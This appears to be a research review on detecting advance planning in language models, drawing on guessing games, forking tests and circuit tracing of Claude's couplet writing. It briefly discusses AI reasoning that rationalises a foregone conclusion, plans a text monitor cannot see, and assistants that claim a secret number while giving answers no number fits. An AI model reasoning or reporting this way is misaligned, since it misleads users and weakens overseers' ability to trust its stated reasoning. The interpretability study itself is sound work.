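# How to tell whether a language model settled on an ending in advance or built it afterwards

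## What it means for a model to settle on an ending first

A large language model is a neural network that continues the text a person gives it. The result often reads as though its ending had been planned from the start. The second line of a couplet rhymes with the first, or a page of reasoning reaches the answer its opening hinted at. A human author who writes this way may have had the ending in mind all along, or may have found it late and been lucky that it fit what was already on the page. Either could also be true of a model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a research summary from the company that makes the Claude models, raises the question of whether a model that writes one word at a time ever plans ahead, and whether its written reasoning is sometimes only "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

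In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) treat unspoken planning as a possible safety risk because a monitor that reads only what a model writes will miss a plan that the model never writes down.

### One token at a time

Models read and write text in tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. One of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and then refine that list through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given layer and token position are the model's activations there. Many papers call them representations, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the two words interchangeably. The activations at one position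 make up the model's state at that point in the text.

Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. A position can read from itself and from earlier positions, but not from later ones. Whatever the network computes at the end of a poem's first line therefore remains available while it writes every word of the second, which makes it possible for the model to settle on an ending early. It doesn't have to, though, because the position that produces the last word can read from the first line directly and compute a rhyme then.

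To produce the next token, the network takes the state at the last position and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampling program draws one token. That token is added to the text, and the network runs again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) note in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of twenty tokens. At each step the network scores only the 50,000 candidates for the next token, not whole continuations, so a distant ending can influence the writing only through those scores.

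In this report, the prefix is all the text the model has received or written up to a chosen point. The target is the later word, answer or choice that we suspect the model fixed early. Emission is the moment the model outputs a given word.

### Chance enters only through the tokens

The prefix and the network's weights (the numbers learned in training) fully determine the activations. Randomness enters afterwards, when the sampling program picks the next token. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) writes this step as token = g(U, S), where S is the text so far and U is a random number between 0 and 1.

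This holds slightly less exactly for commercial services. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation to server load, because the number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and so changes the rounding. These rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, but they can't store a decision about the ending.

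*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains what this means for an assistant that has agreed to think of a secret number. The stored internal state of the conversation is determined by the tokens so far (the prefix), so a random pick that never became a token is not stored anywhere in that state. Hidden reasoning also consists of tokens, and it counts as part of the prefix for as long as the system keeps it. If the prefix alone determines the pick, the network will arrive at the same number on every run.

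A person can choose between two endings at random and remember the choice without revealing it. A standard language model can't, because its state is determined by the text so far and randomness enters only when words are sampled. If the same prefix leads to one ending in half of all reruns and to another in the other half, the state at that point had fixed neither, and the words sampled afterwards determined the ending. To say that a model had settled on an ending "in advance" therefore means that, at a specified position in the text, the prefix produces a state that leads to that ending more or less regardless of what is sampled later.

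### Two orders of choosing, one set of texts

In an invented short mystery, a detective is searching the hall. The next clue must be either muddy boots or a torn glove, and the story must end with either the gardener or the cook as the culprit.

One writer picks the culprit first by flipping a fair coin. This writer then plants the boots with probability 0.9 if the culprit is the gardener and 0.3 if it is the cook. Another writer plants the clue first, choosing the boots with probability 0.6 and the glove with probability 0.4, and picks the culprit only at the last line. This writer names the gardener with probability 0.75 after the boots and 0.125 after the glove.

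| Story | Culprit chosen first | Clue chosen first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots, gardener | 0.50 × 0.90 | 0.60 × 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Glove, gardener | 0.50 × 0.10 | 0.40 × 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Boots, cook | 0.50 × 0.30 | 0.60 × 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Glove, cook | 0.50 × 0.70 | 0.40 × 0.875 | 0.35 |

The two writers produce every story equally often. No careful choice of numbers is behind this. For any ending, and any path of words leading up to it,

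P(ending) × P(path given ending) = P(path) × P(ending given path),

because both sides equal the probability of the whole text. A million stories from either writer would pin down the last column ever more exactly and leave the order of choosing as open as before.

The same rule of probability underlies language modelling in general. Any text, however it was produced, can be described left to right as a chain of next-word probabilities, as Du, Mei and Eisner point out in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023). Left to right is only one of the possible orders, as *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses. So the fact that a model emits words in sequence is not evidence for or against foresight. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the rule concerns only what a next-token predictor can express, and leaves open whether training will teach it to plan.

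A transformer cannot copy the first writer literally, because it has nowhere to record the result of a fair coin flip. Just before the clue, it gives the culprits even odds and has committed to neither. It could still arrive at 0.6 for the boots in different ways. It might represent both culprits and average the clue's probability under each, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3. Or it might have learned in training that such scenes tend to open with boots, without representing a culprit at all. Du and colleagues draw much the same distinction, between planning ahead at the time and consulting a trained network that stores what planning would have yielded.

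Suppose an earlier page points so strongly to the gardener that 99 stories in 100 end with him as the culprit. The model's internal state may already determine that ending before the clue, and the model may mention the boots because of it. Or it may mention them just because boots are common in halls, and choose the gardener only when it reaches the last line. Both processes could produce the same stories with the same frequencies, so telling them apart requires examining the activations or intervening while the model writes.

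### What would count as advance commitment

Advance commitment means that the model's state before the intervening words already fixes the target, and that this state is what produces it. A claim of that kind, for a given position in a text, needs four things to be true:

1. The state at that position carries the target, so that someone who saw only the activations could tell which ending would come.
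2. Changing that state, and nothing else, changes the target.
3. The same change also alters the words in between, in a way that suits the new target.
4. With the state left alone, the target survives when the words in between vary.

If the model in the mystery example settled on the gardener as the culprit before writing the clue, its activations just before the clue would have to indicate the gardener. Replacing them with activations from a story in which the cook will be the culprit would have to make the model name the cook, and make it more likely to mention the glove before that. If someone inserted the glove into the text without changing the earlier activations, the model would still have to name the gardener.

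Much of this comes from Hanna and Ameisen, who require an internal representation that causes the target (forward planning) and also causes a context that suits it (backward planning). They insist on causes because a future token can be readable from a model's activations without any planning. When a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, one could probably read several coming numbers off its activations, yet nobody would say that the task calls for planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a similarly strict definition in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Suppressing the early representation has to change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the target, and remove the target from the text.

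The survival condition is needed because a network can meet the first three conditions without settling on a culprit in advance. Suppose the network's state before the clue determines only the clue, and the last line then follows from the clue, with the boots leading to the gardener and the glove to the cook. The early state carries information about the culprit indirectly, and changing it changes both the culprit and the clue to match. But nothing in the network concerns a culprit until the last line. Forcing the glove onto the page in place of the boots reveals this, because the culprit switches to the cook.

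The survival condition should only be tested with substituted words that leave the target possible, because even an author with a firm plan would drop the gardener if the page suddenly placed him abroad on the night of the theft. Survival alone also proves little. The model can use the whole prefix when it writes the last line, so the gardener may persist because page one incriminates him, whatever the state before the clue contained. The second condition must also hold to tie the result to that state.

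Commitment can also be partial. A state might fix the sound of a rhyme and leave the word open. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of words that rhyme with one another a rhyme family, and a model could settle on a family such as *night*, *light* and *bright* well before it selects a word. A state might also hold a shortlist of two or three candidates, or only make one ending more likely, raising the probability of the gardener from 0.5 to 0.8. The four conditions apply to a family or a shortlist just as they do to a single word, provided that we specify how much the state is supposed to fix, because evidence that a model settled on a rhyme sound doesn't show that it settled on a word.

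### Other ways to arrive at a fitting ending

The simplest alternative is choice at emission, which Nainani and colleagues call improvisation. The model writes the line token by token and picks a rhyming word only when it reaches the last position. The earlier words only have to leave room for a rhyme, and many half-finished lines leave room for several. The sign of improvisation is a representation that affects the line only at the end. Altering it just before the final word changes that word, but altering it earlier changes neither that word nor the words leading up to it.

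Sometimes the prompt leaves only one sensible ending. A question about the capital of France will lead to Paris however the model goes about answering, and the state before the answer will represent Paris because any informed reader could supply it. Cases where the target word is already in the prompt are also hard to judge. Nainani and colleagues label them "can't say", since the network may just be attending to that word. Because the model makes no hidden random choice, reruns that split evenly between two endings show that the state had fixed neither. But if every competent writer would end the same way, agreement between reruns is not evidence that the model settled on the ending in advance. The best evidence comes from prompts that allow several good endings but lead this particular network to the same one almost every time.

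Gradual narrowing lies between an early decision and a late one. The gardener's probability starts at 0.5. The boots raise it to 0.75, and a trail of garden soil on the carpet might raise it to 0.95. The model's state before the scene didn't determine the ending. The text narrowed the choice step by step, until almost none was left by the last line. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe the limiting case in secret-number games. A host who has no number, but gives each guess an answer that would be correct for some number still possible, produces games with exactly the same statistics as an honest host's. Any such text has a point after which the ending is all but settled, but that point comes later than the finished text suggests, and a test at a single position can miss it.

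A model can also invent a reason afterwards. This is one form of post-hoc reconstruction, in which the target, or the justification for it, takes shape late to fit what is already written. Asked why it chose the cook, the model will give a fluent answer, which it can assemble from the visible story whether or not the reasons it gives played any part in the choice. In a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, the model may have settled on the answer first and then built the reasons to reach it. That would be both advance commitment to the answer and reconstruction of the reasons. Maar and colleagues therefore count rationalising as a kind of planning, because a suggested answer must already be influencing the model when the reasoning begins if the reasoning is to aim at it.

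### Four kinds of test

*Probing* uses a small classifier, called a probe, that learns to read one piece of information from a model's activations. An experimenter runs the model on many texts, records the state at a chosen position along with the ending that followed, fits the probe to predict the ending from the state, and then tests it on new texts. The experimenter can vary the texts and the layer and position from which the probe reads, but does not alter the model's run. Success is therefore evidence only that the state carries information about the ending. Ma and Rui point out in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) that attention may have passed rhyme information to a position where no later computation uses it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) also proves that different prompts almost surely give different final states, so the state preserves the whole prompt in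 some form. A sufficiently powerful probe could then work out the likely ending for itself, as a reader of the prompt would.

In a *causal intervention*, the experimenter keeps the prompt and weights fixed and changes activations at a chosen place. Activation patching replaces them with activations from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running a model on "The Louvre is in" and saving its activations, then running it on "The Colosseum is in" with some activations overwritten by the saved ones, and measuring how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. Using similar prompts lets the experimenter vary only the landmark. Restoring an activation in a run where the behaviour has failed tests whether that activation is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting one in a run that works tests whether it is necessary. Neither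 result implies the other. If two components can each produce the behaviour, corrupting only one may change nothing, so a patch without effect is weaker evidence than it looks.

Steering is the other common intervention. The experimenter adds a chosen direction d to a state h, so that h becomes h + αd, where α sets the strength of the push and a negative α suppresses what d represents. Maar and colleagues obtain the direction by subtracting the average activations for one kind of prompt from the average for another. The direction can also come from a feature, a component of the activations that an auxiliary network has found and that tends to stand for one concept, though Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call this notion fuzzy in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One such network is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,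 each with its own strength; *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives the formulas. Steering too hard turns the output into nonsense. The target disappears then too, so Nainani and colleagues don't count such cases as planning.

In regeneration, the experimenter cuts the text at some point and samples the continuation many times. The prefix and every activation up to the cut stay fixed, while the random draws vary. If 97 of 100 continuations name the gardener, the prefix nearly determines that ending, but the count cannot show whether this is because a state in the model represents him or because the prompt left no alternative. Repeating the test with cuts at different points shows where the ending becomes fixed. Maar and colleagues use a variant that removes the first line of a couplet as well as the last word, then has the model fill in the last word. If the rhyme comes back more often than chance,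 the words in between made it more likely even without the first line.

*Counterfactual prompting* changes only one element of the input text, such as a hint or a name, and compares the outputs. Every activation from the altered word onwards may change, so the comparison can show that the element matters but not where in the text the model used it. Outputs can also differ because of random sampling alone, so the experimenter has to sample each version repeatedly. Like regeneration, the method needs no access to activations, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models whose internals are private.

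## Secret numbers and twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The game is a natural test of advance commitment, because the answering player should choose the object before the first question and base every answer on it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how a chatbot can fail this test. When the human gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the human regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. A player who had chosen one object at the start and reported it honestly would name the same object both times.

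Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot produces its answers on the fly, keeping each one consistent with those before it. They describe the objects that still fit as existing "in superposition", and this set shrinks with every answer. "Superposition" is a metaphor here, and they take no position on whether the network represents the set anywhere. They also point out that the chatbot could easily fix this by writing the object in a monologue that the user doesn't see, or in encoded form in the visible conversation.

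### What regeneration can refute

The argument works because all the regenerated replies start from the same prefix, and therefore the same state. If that state had fixed the object as a lamp, and the model's answers reliably matched it, nearly every reply would name a lamp. If some name a lamp and others a teapot, the state had at most narrowed the object to a shortlist.

The result also bears on earlier points in the game. Call the text before the first question E, and the text of a whole game, up to the request to name the object, L. The probability of a lamp at E is an average over all the ways the game could go:

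P(lamp | E) = sum over all L of P(L | E) × P(lamp | L).

This average can be close to 1 only if P(lamp | L) is close to 1 for nearly every likely game. So if the model had settled on a lamp before the first question, regenerating the last reply would produce a lamp in almost any game. If regenerating it produces a mixture of objects, that is also evidence that the model had not settled on one before the first question, unless the game took a very unusual course.

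Agreement at the end of the game does not show that the object was chosen at the start. If 100 regenerations out of 100 name the same object, the chance of a different one is probably below 3%, because a 3% chance would produce such a run less than once in twenty attempts. But the answers given along the way may have forced the agreement. Once they have established that the object is the largest planet in the solar system, every host will name Jupiter, even one that had no object in mind at the start.

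In *Demystifying the oracle*, Tufino (2026) describes a classroom version of the game in which students can rewind a conversation and sample an answer again. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that its object was man-made and then that it was relatively small, and the game ended with a lamp. Of sixteen samples of the answer about size, fourteen were yes and two were no. When the user continued from a no, the model went on to answer that the object transported people and had four wheels, and this game ended with a car. The split alone is weak evidence that the model had not settled on a lamp, since a player thinking of a lamp might waver over "relatively small". The answer about four wheels is better evidence, because a player with a lamp in mind would have said no. Tufino's students also asked why the same kind of model solves textbook physics problems so consistently. Tufino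 attributes this to the problems themselves, which leave very little room for a different answer.

Two open models could report a secret choice when the text specified one, which is evidence against the objection that the model picked an object and merely failed to report it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. The models replied "DONE" as instructed, and their later answers were spread across the ten options. In a control condition, where the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on that number.

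The same control casts doubt on some reports that models' beliefs change during a game. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) branches a guessing game at successive turns, prompts for the secret target in each branch, and measures how often the last target differs from the first. Shkolnikov objects that the question adds new text and so creates a new state, so the answer can change even if no earlier belief did. Shkolnikov's models showed similar drift when the text contained no secret, and almost none when it did.

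### Seventeen models and a number from 1 to 10

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the guessing game to test language models in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. Every trial began with the same two messages. The first asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and the second acknowledged that the model had done so. The model was then asked a single question, whether its number was a particular one from 1 to 10. They asked 17 models each of the ten possible questions 200 times.

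An honest player who has a number x says yes only when i equals x. The probabilities of a yes, added over all ten questions, must therefore come to 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(x = 1) + P(x = 2) + … + P(x = 10) = 1.

The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, and seven of those 11 never answered "yes". It was between 0.2 and 0.65 for three more. Only Llama 3.1 8B (0.980), the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o (1.085) and Llama 3.1 405B (1.195) came near 1. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that hasn't chosen a number is more likely to answer "no" because any single guess has only a one in ten chance of being right.

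A sum well away from 1 rules out an honest player with a number in mind, but a sum of 1 doesn't show that the player has one. A player with no number who answered yes to each question 10% of the time would also score 1. The set-up supports a stricter test. The equation lets x differ from trial to trial, as it would if 200 people each thought of a number. But the model's trials all start from the same text, and so from the same state, so x should be the same in every trial. A model that had committed to a number should confirm that number in all 200 trials and reject the other nine in all 200.

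The table compares that standard with the yes rates Huang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0 the sampler always takes the highest-scoring token.

| Number asked about | 1 to 5 (added up) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 and 10 (added up) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, temperature 1 | 0.145 | 0.2 | 0.605 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 1.085 |
| GPT-4o, temperature 0.1 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.895 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.985 |
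| A player committed to 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At temperature 1, more than half the weight is on 7, a number people also favour when asked to pick one. But GPT-4o denied 7 in about two trials out of five and confirmed 6 in one out of five, so its state before the question made 7 more likely without fixing it. At temperature 0.1, the row looks much more like that of a player who has committed to a number, but temperature only changes how answers are sampled from the scores, and the state behind both rows is the same. At a low enough temperature, any yes probability above one half becomes a near-certain yes and any below it a near-certain no, so a mere preference can produce a clean row.

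GPT-4o's sum of 1.085 also depended on the range. An honest player with a number in mind would have a sum of 1 for every range. When Huang and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 3, GPT-4o's sum rose to 2.18, which means it confirmed more than two of the three numbers on average. For a range of 1 to 20, the sum fell to 0.08.

Another of their experiments shows how a late choice can look like an early one. The model has to think of four numbers and then duplicate, move and discard them as instructed, until one is left. That number must match one that the model set aside earlier. Most models answering without written reasoning got a match in fewer than 6% of 150 attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, got a match in all 150. But R1 could have invented the four numbers after the last question and worked through the routine then. It would also have got a match by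 giving the same number for both answers.

### Contradictions as evidence

If a host has no object in mind, its answers should eventually contradict each other. Huang and colleagues tested this with 60 objects they had ranked by volume, length, weight, density and hardness. A program asked random comparison questions, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant, and stopped the game when no object on the list fitted all the answers, or after 250 questions. GPT-4o lasted 74.55 questions on average before contradicting itself, and GPT-4o-Mini lasted 41.43. GPT-4o reached the limit in 13.5% of its 200 games, and GPT-4o-Mini never reached it.

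Huang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the lack of a stored object, but their own control makes that hard to accept. When they told GPT-4o at every turn which object it was supposed to have in mind, the average barely moved, falling to 68.33 questions, though the share of games that reached the limit rose to 21%. When they also supplied the correct rankings, the average rose to 87.81 and the share to 27.5%. GPT-4o evidently made many mistakes in comparing objects, and would have made them whether or not it had settled on one. A contradiction therefore doesn't show that a host has no secret, since poor judgement can also cause one, and a careful host with no secret may avoid contradictions for a long time.

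### A theorem about secrets, and a gap in it

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that some chatbots cannot host such games even in principle. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows where each guessed letter occurs in it. They require that all the host's replies be correct for one fixed word, and that the conversation leave at least one other word possible until the rules of the game settle which word it is. Their theorem states that no agent can guarantee both if its replies depend only on the public conversation.

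The proof uses a point in the game when two words are still possible. Suppose the player has found that a six-letter word ends in "e" and "t", so it could be "planet" or "basket". The player then guesses "n". The agent should show an "n" in fourth place if the secret is "planet", and reply that there is no "n" if it is "basket". The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the agent's probabilities for its next reply are also the same, and they can't be right for both words. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the agent would randomise in the same way whichever word was the secret.

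This shows that the agent must fail for at least one of the words, assuming that either could be the secret while the conversation stayed the same. But a host could have weights that lead it to "planet" whenever it reads the game's opening message. It stores nothing between turns. At each turn it reads the transcript, arrives at "planet" again and checks the guessed letter against it. All its replies fit that word, though the player can't rule out "basket" from the conversation. This host meets both requirements as Baldelli and colleagues define them. It would fail if the secret were "basket", but its secret is always "planet".

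The theorem rules out a secret that the host drew at random and never wrote down, but not a choice that the model recomputes identically from the transcript at every turn. Such a choice is less private, since anyone with a copy of the model could run it and find the word. But the model would still have committed in advance, because the opening leads to the same word whichever letters the player guesses.

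Models have the favourites that such a host would need. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B gave "planet" more often than any other word, and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python". But the host would also have to pick the same word again after each question. In a demonstration with Gemini 3, the model's reasoning summary for the first turn gave the secret word as "GALAXY", and the player then asked whether it contained an "A". By the next turn, Gemini had lost that word and picked a different one. The summary now gave "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no "A".

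*There is no one there*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more direct test, devised by Gunnar Zarncke. At temperature 0, a model from the French company Mistral announced that it had secretly chosen a whole number between 1 and 100. The experiment then split into two branches, each with a different first question. The model's answer put the number above 50 in one branch and at 50 or below in the other. The author reports the same outcome with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One reader objected that commercial services are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0, and the author replied that a script had checked this for Mistral. If so, only the questions differed between the branches, and the number depended on what the user asked. If the model had recomputed the same number in each branch, its answers would have been compatible.

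### Forking a game

Baldelli and colleagues made such branching into a systematic test. After a program plays four turns against the model, the experimenters fork the conversation. In one copy, they ask the model to reveal its secret. In each of five others, they ask whether the secret is a particular candidate. One candidate is the revealed secret, and the other four are alternatives that also fit the conversation. To pass, the model must confirm the revealed secret and reject every alternative. Unlike regeneration, which repeats one question, forking checks whether the answers to different questions agree.

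They sort the failures into four kinds. In *leakage*, the secret has already appeared in the public conversation. In *over-confirmation*, the model confirms the revealed secret and at least one other candidate. In *state substitution*, it denies the revealed secret but confirms a different one. In *all denial*, it rejects every candidate. Over-confirmation is clear evidence against a single fixed secret. All denial is harder to interpret, since a model with a secret could also refuse to admit it. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) treat that pattern as deception in *Lying to Win*.

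Besides Hangman, Baldelli and colleagues used a game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and the player asks about symptoms. They ran 50 games for each combination of model, game and set-up. The table gives the percentage of games in which the model passed, first with only the public conversation in the prefix and then with all its earlier hidden reasoning included too.

| Game and set-up | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
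|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Diagnosis, public conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |

In the second row, the same models nearly always pass at Hangman when the secret is somewhere in the text they can read, so they understand the game and can answer the test questions. The low scores in the first row must then come mainly from the missing record. Qwen3 32B's results in the diagnosis game don't support that conclusion, because it did badly even with its reasoning kept. Baldelli and colleagues report that it had a strong tendency to leak the illness. Moving the fork made little difference. GPT-OSS 120B passed between 8% and 18% of Hangman games whether the fork came after two, four, six or eight turns.

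A short private note works about as well as a full record of the reasoning. In one design, a separate step rewrites the note after every turn. With this design, GPT-OSS 120B passed 98% of Hangman games and Qwen3 235B passed all of them. Four existing memory systems never got above 14% in Hangman. They store and retrieve parts of the conversation, which doesn't contain the secret word.

Whether a commercial assistant can keep a secret therefore depends partly on how its provider handles hidden reasoning. Kocakir and Ugurdag cite OpenAI guidance in which the system discards reasoning after each turn, although developers can now choose to keep it. Newer Claude models keep it by default. Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model has written the secret there.

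### A host who decides late

Kocakir and Ugurdag chose a game in which a program can check every answer exactly. In Bulls and Cows, the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and no leading zero. There are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 such numbers. For each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many occur elsewhere in the secret. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and 45987 scores −2. After each reply, the program lists the numbers that still fit.

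They simulated an honest host and one who decides late. The honest host draws a number once and scores every guess against it. Before each reply, the late host picks a number at random from those that still fit the earlier replies, scores the guess against it and forgets it.

The late host's games have the same statistics as the honest host's because each possible score has the same probability with either host. Suppose 100 numbers still fit the earlier scores, and 30 of them would give the current guess a score of −2. The honest host's secret is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the probability of −2 is 0.3. The late host picks one of the same 100 at random, so its probability of −2 is also 0.3. The probabilities match at every turn, so they also match over whole games. In 300 simulated games with each host, a player who always guessed a number that still fit needed an average of 5.92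 guesses against either one.

A third host also keeps its replies consistent, but always gives the reply that leaves the most possible numbers. The player needed 8.37 guesses on average against this adversarial host, 41% more. A player might notice the difference over many games, but a single long game is weak evidence because games with an honest host also took as many as eight guesses.

Regenerating a reply can distinguish the honest host from the late one, but only early in the game. In the simulation with an honest host, the median count of numbers that still fitted the replies was 3,864 after one guess, 542 after two, 53.5 after three, 5 after four and 1 after five. If a player asked for the secret after the second guess and kept regenerating the reply, the late host would name a different number almost every time, while the honest host would repeat the same one. After the fifth guess,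 both would usually name the same number every time, because only one would still fit.

Real assistants are much less consistent than the late host. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice, OpenAI's spoken assistant, using a web page that read out the guesses and checked each reply. In every game the assistant said it had picked a number, but by some point between the fourth and seventh turns, no number could fit all its replies. In the fourth game, its first six replies left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the page guessed that number, the assistant scored it +2.

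A host with a real number could also produce contradictions by scoring carelessly, but the end of the games makes that explanation less likely. In four of the five games, the assistant gave a number when asked for it, and each number contradicted at least four of its own replies. In the first game, the number contradicted all eight. In the remaining game, the assistant said it had forgotten. Five games are a small sample, and Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest adding a fork test like that of Baldelli and colleagues in a larger study.

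### Making the commitment checkable

Because a host that chooses its number late can leave the same record as an honest one, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that the host commit to its number before the first guess in a way the player can check later. The assistant's server, rather than the model, draws the secret number and a long random string called a salt. It feeds both into SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a code of fixed length. The assistant announces a short form of that code at the start. When the game ends, the server reveals the number and the salt, and the player's device recomputes the code.

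The function makes it impractical to find another number and salt with the same code, so the server can't switch numbers halfway through. The salt stops the player from finding the secret by computing the code for each of the 27,216 numbers. An ordinary program scores the guesses, which also removes the scoring errors. The late host and the adversarial host couldn't pass this check because they have no number to seal at the start.

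The sealed code differs from the coded record that Shanahan and colleagues mention because neither the model nor the player can recover the number from it. If a model wrote "lamp" into the chat in a simple code, it could read the word back at every later turn and answer accordingly, but a player who knew the code could read it too. With the sealed code, the number exists before the first guess, but it is stored on the server, and the model only passes on the scores.

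## Rhyming couplets in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Guessing games test a model by comparing its answers, but Lindsey and colleagues looked for an early choice inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They studied how it writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at every step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

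The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. Unlike a secret number, it doesn't have to be picked at random, because the first line already favours a few words. Haiku could still have left the choice until it reached the last word. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers thought it would, and set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected to find parallel paths to the final word, one for rhyme and one for sense.

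### From activations to a graph

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at one position at a time. A single neuron in an MLP usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the MLPs using features that are easier to label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

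At layer ℓ, the transcoder reads the model's state x and computes how strongly each feature is active:

a(ℓ) = f(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)).

It then estimates the output of that layer's MLP by adding up contributions from the features at this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

E and D are weight matrices that the transcoder learns in training, and f sets values below a threshold to zero. Training rewards a close match with the real MLP output and penalises using many features at once. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, but only about a hundred tend to be active at any one position. Researchers label a feature by reading texts in which it is active.

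An attribution graph maps how these features led to one output word. To build it, the researchers replace the MLPs with the features, keep the attention patterns from the original run, and add correction terms for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. The input to any feature is then a sum, to which each connected feature contributes its own strength multiplied by the weight of the connection. Starting from the output word, the researchers trace these contributions back through the layers and positions, discard the weak ones, and group related features by hand.

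A graph made this way is only a hypothesis about the model. It shows what information attention moved between positions, but not why. A transcoder can also produce the right output by a different computation from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose workings are known, where the transcoder replaces a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by changing the activity of features in Haiku itself.

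### Two words at the line break

Tracing back from the output "rabbit" reveals important features at the newline token, which sits between "grab it," and the first word of the second line. Features at the word "it" activate features for its rhyme sound, which activate features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for both candidates then contribute to features at the end of the second line that make Haiku more likely to output "rabbit".

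Anyone who saw only these activations could tell that the line was likely to end in "rabbit" or "habit". The activations therefore contain information about the target, as advance commitment requires, but they narrow it only to two words. Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as holding alternative plans in parallel. "Rabbit" was evidently the more likely of the two, but a single line written by always taking the most likely token doesn't show how often the line would end in "rabbit" under ordinary sampling.

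The couplet's ending is also easy to predict. Most people who read about a carrot and then "grab it" would think of a rabbit, so it is not very surprising that the model's state contains the idea of one. Changing that state gives stronger evidence.

### Changing the planned word

In their first interventions, Lindsey and colleagues kept the earlier words of the second line in place, changed features only at the line break, and measured the effect on the last word. When they suppressed the features for the rhyme sound, the line ended in "jaguar", as Perrigo reported in *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. "Jaguar" fits the line's mention of starving but doesn't rhyme with "grab it". When they suppressed "rabbit" instead, the last word became "habit". Injecting a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem, made "green" the last word.

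Changing the state at the line break therefore changes the ending, as it should if the model settled on the ending in advance. The words in between stayed the same, so the early state can't have determined only the start of the line and left the ending to follow from that.

The switch to "habit" is evidence of planning because the researchers suppressed "rabbit" before the line began. Without that timing, the switch would be weak evidence, because English has few rhymes for "grab it" and a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would probably also use "habit" if something kept it from using "rabbit".

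They then let Haiku write the whole line again under the same interventions. With "rabbit" suppressed, the line ended in "a powerful habit", and the comparison "like a starving" disappeared. An attribution graph for the word "like" also suggests that the "rabbit" features led to the comparison, because those features, at the line break, contribute to features that are active before phrases such as "like a". With "green" injected, Haiku wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

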